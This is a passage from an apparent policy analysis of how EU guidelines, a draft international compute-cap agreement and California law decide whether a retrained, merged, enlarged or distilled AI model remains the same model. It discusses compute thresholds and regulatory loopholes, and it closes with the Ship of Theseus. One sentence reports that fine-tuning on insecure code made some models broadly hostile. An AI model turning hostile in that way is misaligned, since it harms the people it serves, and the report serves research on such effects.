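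The difference is deliberate. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft with the final text, lists the threshold's restriction to outsiders as a clarification.

Under the rule, the result for the mathematics model Llemma depends on who did the training. The training that turned Llama 2 into Llemma used 37.5% as many tokens as Llama 2's own training, which is over a third. But Meta, which made Llama 2, did most of that additional training when it turned Llama 2 into CodeLlama. Other researchers then trained CodeLlama further to make Llemma, using far fewer than a third as many tokens as Llama 2's training. If they had done all the additional training, they would have exceeded the one-third limit with the same model.

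There is a good argument for treating original providers and outsiders differently when the ordinary duties apply. The original provider is already responsible for every version it makes, so the threshold sets the point at which an outsider should become a provider and take on responsibility too. The argument doesn't apply to exempt models, because their provider's duties are on hold. If M's own developer retrained it beyond recognition, nobody would be responsible for the new version until the grace period ended, and that developer is probably the one best able to improve M.

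The rule also favours companies that were in the market early. A newcomer that starts from M's published weights and trains heavily must comply straight away, while M's developer can do the same work and comply later. It isn't always clear who made a modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's online service, the customer chooses the data but the company keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case, with control of the weights as an important factor. An outsider might also get M's grace period by persuading M's developer to commission the work.

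One law firm argued in 2025 for removing the difference by exempting every modification of an exempt model, whoever makes it. That would treat competitors alike, and outsiders wouldn't have to build on a model whose provider doesn't yet have to give them documentation. But an outsider's duties usually cover only its own modification, which it can document without help. The larger problem is that anyone could download M, train it on 50 trillion tokens and claim the exemption. In the EU the exemption would last only until August 2027. Under a licensing regime with a permanent exemption, few new models would soon need a license, since most could start from an old one. Applying the one-third limit to M's developer as well would also remove the difference, without creating this loophole.

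### What counts as training compute

A limit in FLOP needs clear rules for which compute counts. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, it counts nearly all the compute that made the model more capable, including compute used to generate non-public training data.

The choice matters most for reinforcement learning and similar methods, in which a model produces many answers and learns from some of them. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Producing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. Each token the developer keeps therefore counts as 6 FLOP per parameter under the narrow definition and 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 under the broad one. With an allowance of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider could train M on 5 trillion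 kept tokens under the narrow definition and 1.15 trillion under the broad one. M seems to fall under the narrow definition, although one could argue that generating an answer contributes directly to the update that follows.

Neither definition includes experiments that help only because the researchers learn from them. A company could spend ten times the cost of the final run on finding a better training method and report only the final run.

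The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. That is a generous margin for a limit based on the ratio of two estimates. A developer's figure for the original training could be too high by 30% of the reported value, and an outsider's figure for the modification could be too low by 30% of its reported value. If so, a modification reported as 30% of the original would actually be about 56%.

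### A cap on every run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement with a much lower limit that applies to everyone. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence while letting people keep using today's systems. The agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could train M from scratch, since that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

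Engineers normally use "post-training" for the stages that follow pretraining. The draft extends the word to any training of a model that predates the agreement. It caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP per run and requires monitoring from 10²², so a developer can't escape the lower cap by calling its work continued pretraining. For M, the cap is 1.6% of the original compute, or about 240 billion tokens, and monitoring begins at about 24 billion. An ordinary fine-tuning run on 1 billion tokens would need no approval.

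It makes sense to cap further training of an old model at a tenth of the cap for new models, because the old model has a head start. After one run at the cap, M would have had 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in total, more than six times what anyone could lawfully put into a new model. If the caps were the same, every developer would start from the strongest old model it could find.

Unlike the European share, a fixed cap is stricter for larger models:

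| Parameters | Tokens allowed by a cap of 10²³ FLOP | Tokens allowed by one third, if the original learned from 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 5 trillion |
| 70 billion (Model M) | 240 billion | 5 trillion |
| 700 billion | 24 billion | 5 trillion |

The Commission wanted to avoid treating models differently according to their size. For an agreement that aims to hold back the most capable models, this different treatment is an advantage, since larger models are usually more capable. The cap is also tight for real models near M's size. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so a run at the cap would add 2.5% to the first total and 2% to the second.

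Enforcement relies on control of the chips. The draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or equivalent computing power, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each delivers 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half its peak speed at low precision, together they reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²³ in about 72 days. The owner of a lawful cluster could therefore exceed the cap on M without an inspector seeing it. Larger runs would be much harder to hide, since 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same cluster more than four years.

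The cap applies to each run, so it also matters whether a developer may follow one run with another. The same problem arises with any limit on single changes.

### American definitions

California's legislature tried to define derivative models in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. An unmodified copy of such a model counted as a "covered model derivative", as did a copy combined with other software or fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The original developer would have had to consider the harm that derivatives might cause. Fine-tuning with more compute than that, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model, and the company that did the fine-tuning would have been responsible for it.

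The bill's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 30% of the original compute for a model that only just qualified, at 10²⁶ FLOP, but 3% for a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The first figure is close to the one-third threshold the Commission later chose. Like the European rule, the bill used the amount of training to decide who was responsible, and it wasn't meant to decide whether an old model kept an exemption.

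SB 53, the California law that took effect in January 2026, has no separate category for derivative models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer must initially decide whether a change qualifies. Someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if they use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP on it.

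M's developer would have to add 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly fifteen times the compute of its original training, before M counted as a frontier model under California law.

An academic proposal falls between the European and the international limits. It would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, which for M is 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Applied to M, the limits compare as follows:

| Rule | Additional compute | Share of M's original | Tokens | Above the limit |
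|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, monitoring | 10²² FLOP | 0.16% | 24 billion | The run needs approval |
| EU, outsider who can't estimate M's compute | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.5% | 79 billion | The outsider becomes a provider |
| Draft agreement, cap | 10²³ FLOP | 1.6% | 240 billion | The run is illegal |
| Academic proposal | 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 15% | 2.3 trillion | The fine-tuning counts |
| EU, outsider | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33% | 5 trillion | The outsider becomes a provider |
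| EU, M's developer | No limit | – | – | M remains the same model |
| California, SB 53 | 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,490% | 223 trillion | M becomes a frontier model |

The limits differ partly because they serve different purposes. A company that exceeds the European limit has to write some documents, while one that exceeds the limit in the draft agreement has broken an arms-control deal. One third looks too high for a licensing regime that wants to stop old models from being turned into new frontier models, because the Commission didn't intend it for that purpose.

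### How well compute tracks change

All these limits assume that more training means more change. That is roughly true when the training stays the same in kind, though the returns are small. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

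The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens. For M, the formula gives a loss of 1.857. Training on another 5 trillion tokens of the same kind of data lowers it to 1.851, or by about 0.35%. M is outside the range of the original experiments, so the exact figures are only a guide, but an outsider could evidently use the whole European allowance without changing M much.

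Other kinds of training change a model far more for the same compute. DeepSeek reported that making its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours and that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took another 147,000, or about 5%. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, up from V3's 39.2%. An outsider who had done this to V3 would have been far below the one-third threshold. If the chips did as much computation per hour in both stages, 5% of R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about 2 × 10²³, twice the draft agreement's cap. But chips usually do less computation per hour in reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek did the work in several runs, so it might have stayed under the cap.

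Harmful changes can take even less compute. The fine-tuning that made some models broadly hostile used 6,000 examples of insecure code. At an assumed 500 tokens each, one pass would take 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on M, one part in five million of the original compute. Any compute limit low enough to exclude this fine-tuning would also exclude ordinary repairs.

Developers have been spending more on the stages after pretraining. DeepSeek said the post-training budget of its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, was more than 10% of the pretraining cost, and xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at pretraining scale. An outsider who did that much further training on a model would easily pass the one-third threshold. But under paragraph 23, an original provider could build several generations of products from one pretraining run, each much more capable than the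 last, and all of them would count as the same model.

### Limits that loosen with time

Barnett cites yearly efficiency gains of a factor of 3 to 60 for training in general, which may not hold for retraining an old model. If they did, after one year at the slowest rate, the one-third allowance for M would achieve as much as 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP does today, the amount used in M's entire original training. At the fastest rate, the draft agreement's much smaller cap would achieve nearly as much, also after one year.

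Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limits they propose to become more capable for this reason. They would let the coalition change the thresholds and would also restrict research into better training algorithms. A domestic licensing agency is unlikely to have power over research, so it would have to lower the allowance as methods improved.

That works only for a while. A cap of 10²³ FLOP that fell by a factor of 3 each year would reach 4.2 × 10²⁰ after five years, which is the compute needed to fine-tune M on 1 billion tokens. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, it would reach that level in about 16 months. Unless the compute needed for repairs fell at the same pace, the developer would then need a licence to fix an ordinary fault. An agency could avoid this by keeping a small fixed compute allowance for repairs and testing the repaired model's behaviour, since the amount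 of compute is a poor guide to the effects of training at that scale.

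## Merged models, distilled models and changed architectures

A compute allowance assumes that a changed model has one parent and was made by training that parent further. Merging breaks both assumptions because it combines the weights of several models arithmetically, using almost no compute. A distilled model has a teacher but inherits none of its weights. Changing a model's architecture can leave all its old weights in place.

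### How merging works

The simplest method is weighted averaging. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the formula as

merged = a₁ × W₁ + a₂ × W₂ + …, where a₁ + a₂ + … = 1

Here W₁ and W₂ are the models' weights, and a₁ and a₂ are their shares. If a weight is 12 in model X and 9 in model Y, an equal average sets it to 10.5.

Spherical interpolation, or slerp, moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, which keeps their length from shrinking:

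merged = [sin((1 − t)ω) × W₁ + sin(tω) × W₂] / sin ω

The angle between the two sets of weights is ω, and t runs from 0 (all W₁) to 1 (all W₂). Two fine-tunes of one base might have a cosine similarity of 0.99. At t = 0.5, the formula then multiplies each set by 0.501, so the result is almost a plain average. For two unrelated models at right angles, it multiplies each set by 0.707.

A third method, task arithmetic, adds up the differences between fine-tuned models and their base. *ResMerge* (2026) writes it as

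merged = W₀ + λ × [(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀) + …]

where W₀ is the base and λ sets how strongly to apply the differences. If the base value of the weight above is 10, X has moved it by +2 and Y by −1. With λ = 1 the merged weight is 11, and with λ = 0.5 it is 10.5, the plain average again. Two popular refinements, TIES and DARE, thin out the differences before adding them, so that the models interfere less with one another.

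Averaging two copies of Model M takes about three operations per weight, or 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP. That is one ten-trillionth of the compute that the one-third rule allows an outsider to use on M.

### Why the parents are usually relatives

In the earlier network with two hidden units, the weights 3, −1, 2, 5 and the reordered copy −1, 3, 5, 2 both give 6 for an input of 1 and 10 for an input of −2. Averaging them gives the weights 1, 1, 3.5, 3.5, which produce 7 and 0 for the same inputs. The outputs change because each hidden unit was averaged with the other unit instead of with its own copy.

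Separately trained models have this problem in every layer. Fine-tunes of one base mostly don't, because fine-tuning keeps each unit in place and changes the weights only slightly. Researchers predict how well two models will average from the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights minus the loss of the worse model. Song and Zheng call a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition for keeping that barrier low. Their bound on the damage from averaging two models equally grows with the square of the distance between them, so heavily retrained descendants are riskier to merge than light fine-tunes.

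Some methods match up the units of unrelated models before averaging them, but *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) finds that merging research overwhelmingly assumes the same starting weights, architecture and often tokenizer. The non-exempt partner in a merge with M will therefore usually be a relative of M, such as a descendant that someone trained past the legal limit or a new model built from the same base.

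### Recovering the recipe from the weights

*modelDNA*, a tool Bin Adil and Aamir published in July 2026, can often identify which models went into a suspected merge, and in what proportions, from a small sample of the weights. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large table of weights. The blocks' positions depend only on the table's role, layer and size, so they are the same in every model of the same shape. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes and requires downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes.

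If the merged model is a weighted average, its sampled numbers are the same weighted average of the parents' samples. The tool therefore looks for the shares that best reproduce them:

y ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

where y is the merged model's sample and x₁ and x₂ are the parents'. Solving this directly gives noise, because the parents share a base and their samples are nearly the same. Bin Adil and Aamir instead require the shares to add up to 1, which lets them subtract the base, x₀, from everything:

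y − x₀ ≈ a₁(x₁ − x₀) + a₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Suppose the base has weights (10, 10), the two parents have (10.2, 10) and (10, 10.4), and the merged model has (10.12, 10.16). Subtracting the base's weights leaves (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.4) for the parents and (0.12, 0.16) for the merged model. The first parent's share must therefore be 0.12/0.2 = 0.6, and the second's must be 0.16/0.4 = 0.4.

Adding a second candidate parent nearly always improves the fit a little, so a good fit doesn't prove that a merge took place. The tool therefore measures how much of the best single parent's error disappears when it allows a mixture. This gain is close to 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge that was later fine-tuned, and about 0.25 for an ordinary fine-tune without a merge, so the tool reports a merge only when the gain is above 0.30.

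Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on three models with documented origins, all descended from Mistral 7B:

| Model | Documented recipe | Recovered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | Slerp of two fine-tunes, with shares that vary by layer | Attention shares correct to within 0.048 in every layer; gain 0.78 | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | Three fine-tunes at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, merged with DARE | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291; gain 0.219 | Ambiguous |
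| AlphaMonarch-7B | Fine-tune of Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B, about 0 for two decoys | Single parent |

The estimated proportions for Monarch were correct to within 0.011, but the tool did not classify it as a merge. DARE's random deletions had added noise about as large as the fine-tuning differences, and two of the parent models had changed in almost the same way.

Three models from one family are little evidence for a method that might decide a model's legal status. The tool also can't identify a parent that isn't on its list of candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch off the list for AlphaMonarch, the fit assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent, though the low gain kept the tool from reporting a merge. A developer that merged M with an unpublished model could therefore prevent an inspector from identifying the other parent. Shuffling or rotating the weights also defeats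 the comparison, and the tool rejects merges that change the number of layers.

### Whether a merge with a non-exempt model is exempt

Suppose a developer merges M with a newer, non-exempt model. A rule could exempt the result if M's share is more than half, but one difficulty is that the share depends on how it is calculated. NeuralPipe's published recipe gives each parent about half when averaged over all layers, but *modelDNA*'s overall fit put the split at 64% to 36%, because such a fit gives more influence to the layers where the parents differ most. Under task arithmetic, a share can even be negative. With two fine-tunes and λ = 1, the formula reduces to W₁ + W₂ − W₀, which gives the fine-tunes 100% each and the base minus 100%.

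A majority rule is also trivially easy to cheat. Let T be any model with M's architecture, including one that a developer trained from nothing last week. The developer computes

N = (T − 0.51 × M) / 0.49

and then merges 51% of M with 49% of N. The result is T exactly. If a weight is 10 in M and 3 in T, N's value is about −4.29, and 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 4.29 comes to 3. N would be useless as a model, but nothing in a majority rule requires the parents to work. An inspector who accepted N as a parent would even find the claimed 51% in the weights.

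The opposite rule treats every merge as a new model. It is easy to state, but developers routinely average checkpoints during training, and M itself may be an average. Song and Zheng describe WiSE-FT, a technique that averages a fine-tuned model with the original to recover abilities that fine-tuning had weakened. If M's developer did this after a security patch, the average would be closer to M than the patched version was, yet only the patched version would be exempt.

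A rule that a merged model is exempt only if all its parents are exempt avoids both problems. M stays exempt when averaged with its own exempt versions, but not when merged with a new, unlicensed model in any proportion. People who merge in even a small non-exempt fine-tune lose the exemption for the whole model, which seems acceptable because they can leave the fine-tune out.

This rule still needs a limit on total training. Suppose ten firms each train M up to the legal maximum on a different skill, and an eleventh merges the results. Every parent is exempt, but the merged model contains ten times the training the law allows for any one of them. According to Song and Zheng, merging preserves the parents' skills best when their changes affect different weights or don't conflict in direction, so the merged model might well keep all ten skills. The regulator would have to add up the training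 done on every parent since the baseline and compare the total with the legal maximum.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) mentions regulating developers or model families, instead of single models, as another way to handle closely related models. Merges between members of M's family would then raise no question of identity. But an exemption for the whole family would also cover the successors that licensing authorities most want to examine.

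### How existing rules count a merge

Under paragraph 121 of the European Commission's guidelines, a provider deciding whether a merged model poses systemic risk must include the compute used to train the weights that went into it. Training M took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Merging M with another model that took as much brings the total to 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk without any new training.

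That sum is right for two models trained separately, but such models seldom merge well. Merges usually combine two fine-tunes of the same base, a case the guidelines don't mention. If each firm fine-tuned M on 1 billion tokens, the training actually done was M's pretraining plus two runs of 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, still about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Adding the parents' totals would count M's pretraining twice and again give 1.26 × 10²⁵. Anyone with enough memory could then make a model with presumed systemic risk by averaging two hobbyists' fine-tunes of M, or even M with itself.

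Counting the base once is the better reading. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the base run contributed only once. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that proposes hard caps on AI computation, counts the set of all computations that could have affected a model's output. This leads to the same answer, because a set contains each computation only once.

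Paragraph 121 doesn't settle when a merged model began. The grace period for older models covers a model from its pretraining run onward, but a merged model can have two such runs, one before August 2025 and one after. If the same company did both, it could argue that merging is ordinary development of the older model, since paragraph 23 lists merging among the techniques that blur a model's boundaries. The newer parent model alone would have had to comply immediately, so accepting that argument would let a company postpone its duties by merging in weights from an older model.

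The draft international agreement has a different gap. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Averaging models' parameters in fixed shares optimises nothing, so it probably isn't a training run. Choosing the shares by trial and error is a kind of search, so it could qualify. But testing 1,000 candidate merges of M on a million tokens each takes only 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a seventieth of the monitoring threshold.

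The caps on single runs therefore matter more than the merge itself. A hundred groups could each train M without approval, using slightly less than 10²² FLOP, and then average the results. Together they would have used almost 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly ten times the cap for further training of an old model. Song and Zheng cite ColD Fusion, which repeats this cycle of separate fine-tuning and averaging to keep improving a shared base. The coalition could reasonably treat the whole cycle as one process that optimises M's weights, but it would have to know that the groups were working together.

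### Changed architectures

Adding layers is one of the simplest ways to enlarge a finished model. The Korean company Upstage did this in 2023 with SOLAR 10.7B. It took two copies of Mistral 7B, each with 32 layers, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and stacked what remained. The resulting 48 layers included all 32 of Mistral's, 16 of them twice. The new model performed worse than Mistral at first, and Upstage continued pretraining until its performance recovered. Although SOLAR was built entirely from Mistral's layers, *modelDNA* found no match between the two, because it compares models layer by layer and stops when the numbers of layers differ.

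In upcycling, the method at issue in the Pangu dispute, the developer copies each feed-forward block several times and adds a small router to select among the copies. The copies specialise as training continues. If about 56 billion of M's 70 billion weights are in feed-forward blocks, a model with eight copies of each block has roughly 460 billion weights. All of them except the router's start as copies of weights in M.

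Upcycling itself uses no training compute, but it changes what further training can achieve. In 2024, He and colleagues at Nvidia upcycled a 15-billion-parameter model and trained it on 1 trillion tokens, an eighth of the original's training data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.3% for the original architecture trained on the same trillion tokens. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that enlarging a trained model takes 20% to 76% less compute than training one of the same size from scratch. They recommend that compute thresholds account for this saving.

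In 2024, Meta added vision to its Llama 3.1 models by training an image encoder and extra layers that feed the encoder's output into the language model, whose weights it left unchanged. The additions brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 11 billion parameters and the 70-billion-parameter model to 90 billion. A hash of the language model's weights would still match the original, although the full model could now interpret photographs and charts.

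Other changes keep the model's size or reduce it:

- A new tokenizer replaces the tables that link tokens to numbers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, M's two tables would hold about 2.1 billion weights, or 3% of the model. The other 97% survive, but the developer has to train the new tables.
- A longer context can leave the number of weights unchanged. Meta extended the largest Llama 3.1 model from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens by training on about 800 billion tokens, some 5% of its pretraining data.
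- Pruning removes weights. In 2023, Xia and colleagues cut Llama 2 7B down to 2.7 billion parameters, about 40% of the original, and then trained it on 50 billion tokens, or 2.5% of what Llama 2 had learned from.

The share of original weights that survive is a poor measure of a modified model's risk. The upcycled model keeps all of its parent's weights and could gain the most capability, while the pruned model keeps the smallest share and can do less than its parent. A limit on added weights would match the risk better. Under that limit, a developer could shrink an exempt model freely but would need approval to enlarge it, including to add a new type of input such as images.

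Neither the European guidelines nor the draft agreement has such a limit. Under the guidelines, a provider that enlarges its own model still has the same model. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had proposed a stricter rule, under which a provider's own modification would create a distinct model once it used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At M's original size, that is enough compute to train on 7 billion tokens. Size does affect how the one-third rule applies to outsiders, but only indirectly. An outsider who enlarged M to 105 billion parameters could train it on 3.3 trillion tokens before reaching the limit, compared with 5 trillion for M itself and 10 trillion for a version pruned to half M's size.

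In the draft agreement, the compute cap depends on whether the enlarged model counts as new. A developer could build a larger model around M's layers, call it new and claim ten times the compute allowed for further training of M. The draft's definition of pretraining is a good argument against that claim, because it covers only the run in which a model's parameters are "initially optimized", and M's parameters already have been. The argument gets weaker as the proportion of new weights rises, and the draft sets no proportion at which the model becomes new.

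### Distillation in the compute rules

In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to each possible next token, or to predict text the teacher wrote. Pistillo and Villalobos cite MiniMA, which its developers distilled from Llama 2 7B with a fiftieth of the compute. Their working estimate is that distillation reduces compute by up to ten times, though they acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure this.

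Suppose M writes 1 trillion tokens of text and a developer trains a new 8-billion-parameter student on them. The training takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP and writing the text takes 1.4 × 10²³. M's own training took 6.3 × 10²⁴, which dwarfs both. Almost everything therefore depends on whether the teacher's training counts:

| Counting rule | Compute counted for the student |
|---|---|
| European Commission, if the text is public | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP |
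| European Commission, if the text is private | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Casper and colleagues, if M is openly available | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Casper and colleagues, if M is not openly available | 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The European figures are for judging systemic risk, and they exclude the teacher's training under paragraph 122. Under the narrower count for ordinary duties, the student's 4.8 × 10²² FLOP is below the indicative threshold of 10²³ for a general-purpose model. Even those duties might therefore not apply to the student, although the Commission can still classify it based on its capabilities. If the developer had averaged M's weights into another model instead of copying M's behaviour, all of M's compute would have counted.

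According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's 2025 draft did count teacher models. They warn of a "distillation loophole" and give DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. R1 was built on V3's base weights, so a lineage record would have to name exact checkpoints. If it used only product names, it would list each model as the other's ancestor.

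Casper and colleagues would not count the compute of teacher models that anyone can download for free, because records for such models are often poor and everyone already has access to their abilities. They would still count models that the same developer released shortly before, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model just to keep its compute out of the count.

### Whether a distilled model should inherit the exemption

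One argument for letting a student inherit M's exemption is that people could use it in place of M. A smaller model that imitates M is cheaper to run and, if it learns only from M, will probably be no more capable. It also looks arbitrary to exempt a pruned copy of M but not a student, since some developers combine the two methods. They prune a model and then use the original as a teacher to repair the damage, so the result inherits both weights and behaviour. If the exemption is meant to let society keep the abilities it already has, it shouldn't matter much whether developers used pruning, distillation or both.

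A regulator would have to rely on the developer's records to identify distillation, since weight tests can't detect it and behavioural tests can't show whether two models behave alike because of distillation or because they share training data.

A student can also exceed its teacher's level, because it can learn from several teachers or go on to reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos note that students may surpass their teachers in kickstarting, a related technique for training game-playing agents. A student may also learn very little from its teacher. Any large collection of recent web text contains the output of older models, so nearly every new model has learned something from exempt ones. If that were enough for an exemption, a developer could train a frontier model from scratch, include some of M's answers in the data and avoid licensing. The law would have to set a minimum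 share of training that must come from the teacher and a maximum level of ability for the student.

These objections to a student inheriting an exemption have much less force against it inheriting a restriction. A company could train a powerful model above a compute threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled version that falls below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would cover the student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. As an alternative, they suggest a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. A licensing law could therefore pass on a teacher's restrictions to its students but not its exemption. Developers would then have a reason to hide their teachers, whereas they would disclose them to claim an exemption. Inspectors would need access to the training data to detect a hidden teacher.

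The draft agreement would treat M's student as a new model, so the higher cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would apply. A developer that wanted to improve on M might therefore prefer to start from the student. With a tenfold saving in compute, a run at that cap could achieve what would otherwise take 10²⁵ FLOP, more than M's original training used. The coalition could prevent this by leaving distillation off its list of approved techniques, since runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on that list.

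## Many small changes and the Ship of Theseus

Most of the limits in the draft agreement and the European guidelines apply to one change at a time. A developer that wants to turn Model M into something far stronger can therefore try to split the work into steps that each stay within the limits. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether something that changes gradually remains the same thing. Each of their answers requires rejecting a different assumption, and so does any legal rule on the question.

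### Two ships with one name

Plutarch, quoted in the teaching handout *The Ship of Theseus*, says that the Athenians kept the ship in which Theseus had come home and replaced its planks with new timber as they decayed. He adds that the ship became philosophers' standard example in arguments about things that grow. Some held that it was still the same ship, and others that it wasn't.

Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder in *De Corpore* (1655). He imagined a man who kept the old planks as they were removed and later put them back together in the same order, making a second ship. The repaired ship has an unbroken history, and the rebuilt one has all the original wood. If both are the ship of Theseus, one ship is in two places at once, which Hobbes thought absurd.

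Saving a new version of a model normally leaves the old file in place, so each patch produces counterparts to both of Hobbes's ships. The patched version, like the repaired ship, takes over M's work, while the old file, like the ship rebuilt from the old planks, has all of M's numbers. The old file has a better claim to be the original than the rebuilt ship did, because it was never taken apart.

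In a footnote, Pacchiardi and colleagues raise another variant, in which every part of a model has changed but the model behaves as before. A 4-bit copy of M comes close to this.

### The argument

Call the registered version M₀ and its successors M₁, M₂ and so on, up to M₁₀₀. The argument then has four lines:

1. A small change never makes a different model, so each version is the same model as the one before it.
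2. If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.
3. Therefore M₁₀₀ is the same model as M₀.
4. But M₁₀₀ has had far more training and can do things that M₀ never could, so it is not the same model.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so at least one of lines 1, 2 and 4 must go.

Line 2 is the hardest to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) derives it from Leibniz's Law, the principle that if two names refer to the same thing, whatever is true of it under one name is true under the other. If B is the same thing as C, then "being the same thing as C" is true of B, so it must also be true of A if A is the same thing as B.

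The European Commission in effect rejects line 4. For the original provider, it treats everything that follows the large pretraining run as the same model, however much training that involves. This is consistent, but it leaves the exemption without a limit.

Aristotle answered by dividing changes into accidental ones, such as painting a house, and essential ones, such as burning it down. A statute could do the same by listing a model's essential features, perhaps the number of layers, the tokenizer and the types of input it accepts. But ordinary training changes none of these, so M₁₀₀ could have the same architecture as M₀ and still be a frontier model.

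### Strict and loose sameness

In 1736 Joseph Butler, an English bishop, wrote that a man who swears the same tree has stood in one place for fifty years means only that it is the same for "all the purposes of property and uses of common life". Butler thought that, strictly speaking, it was a different tree, because its matter had changed.

Roderick Chisholm developed this distinction in *Person and Object* (1976). Suppose a table consists of parts A and B on Monday, B and C on Tuesday, and C and D on Wednesday. Strictly, there have been three tables, each taking the place of the one before. The table that lasted all three days is a succession of these tables, which people call one table for convenience.

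On this view, line 1 is strictly false, since any change makes a different thing. A weight hash tests for strict sameness. Any looser sameness is a convention, and a judge would find no underlying fact about whether M₁₀₀ is M₀, so a legislature that wants to exempt patched models has to write the convention down. Butler's tree example also suggests how to write it, because how much sameness a witness has to swear to depends on what the lawsuit is about.

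### The same what?

Hobbes thought the answer depends on the name one uses. A river is the same if it flows from the same source, and a city is the same if its acts come from the same institution, even after all its citizens have died. He took "ship" to mean wood in a certain shape, so a ship with some new planks is only partly the same.

Peter Geach went further in the 1960s and denied that anything is simply "the same" as anything else. He argued that sameness is always relative to a kind of thing, and that two things can be the same F without being the same G. M and its patched version might be the same product but different sequences of numbers. If he was right, a law that exempts "the same model" is incomplete. It could reasonably treat a retrained M as the same model for copyright paperwork and as a different one for safety tests.

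David Wiggins agreed in *Sameness and Substance* (1980) that one has to ask "the same what?", but denied that the answers could conflict. In his version of the puzzle, priests favour the repaired ship, which still sails, and antiquarians favour the one with the old wood. They disagree because they want different things. M's customers are like the priests, since they need a service that keeps working. An inspector is more like an antiquarian and wants the file the developer registered. A regime can satisfy both by exempting the repaired version and keeping the registered file as the baseline.

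The argument loses much of its force because a model can stop being exempt without ceasing to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes kinds that a thing belongs to for as long as it exists from kinds it can leave, such as "child". "Exempt model" is also a kind that a thing can leave. Even if M₁₀₀ is M₀, it may have stopped being exempt, just as a person who grows up no longer qualifies for a child's train ticket. The law only has to define when the exemption ends, and can leave open whether M still exists.

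### Vague boundaries

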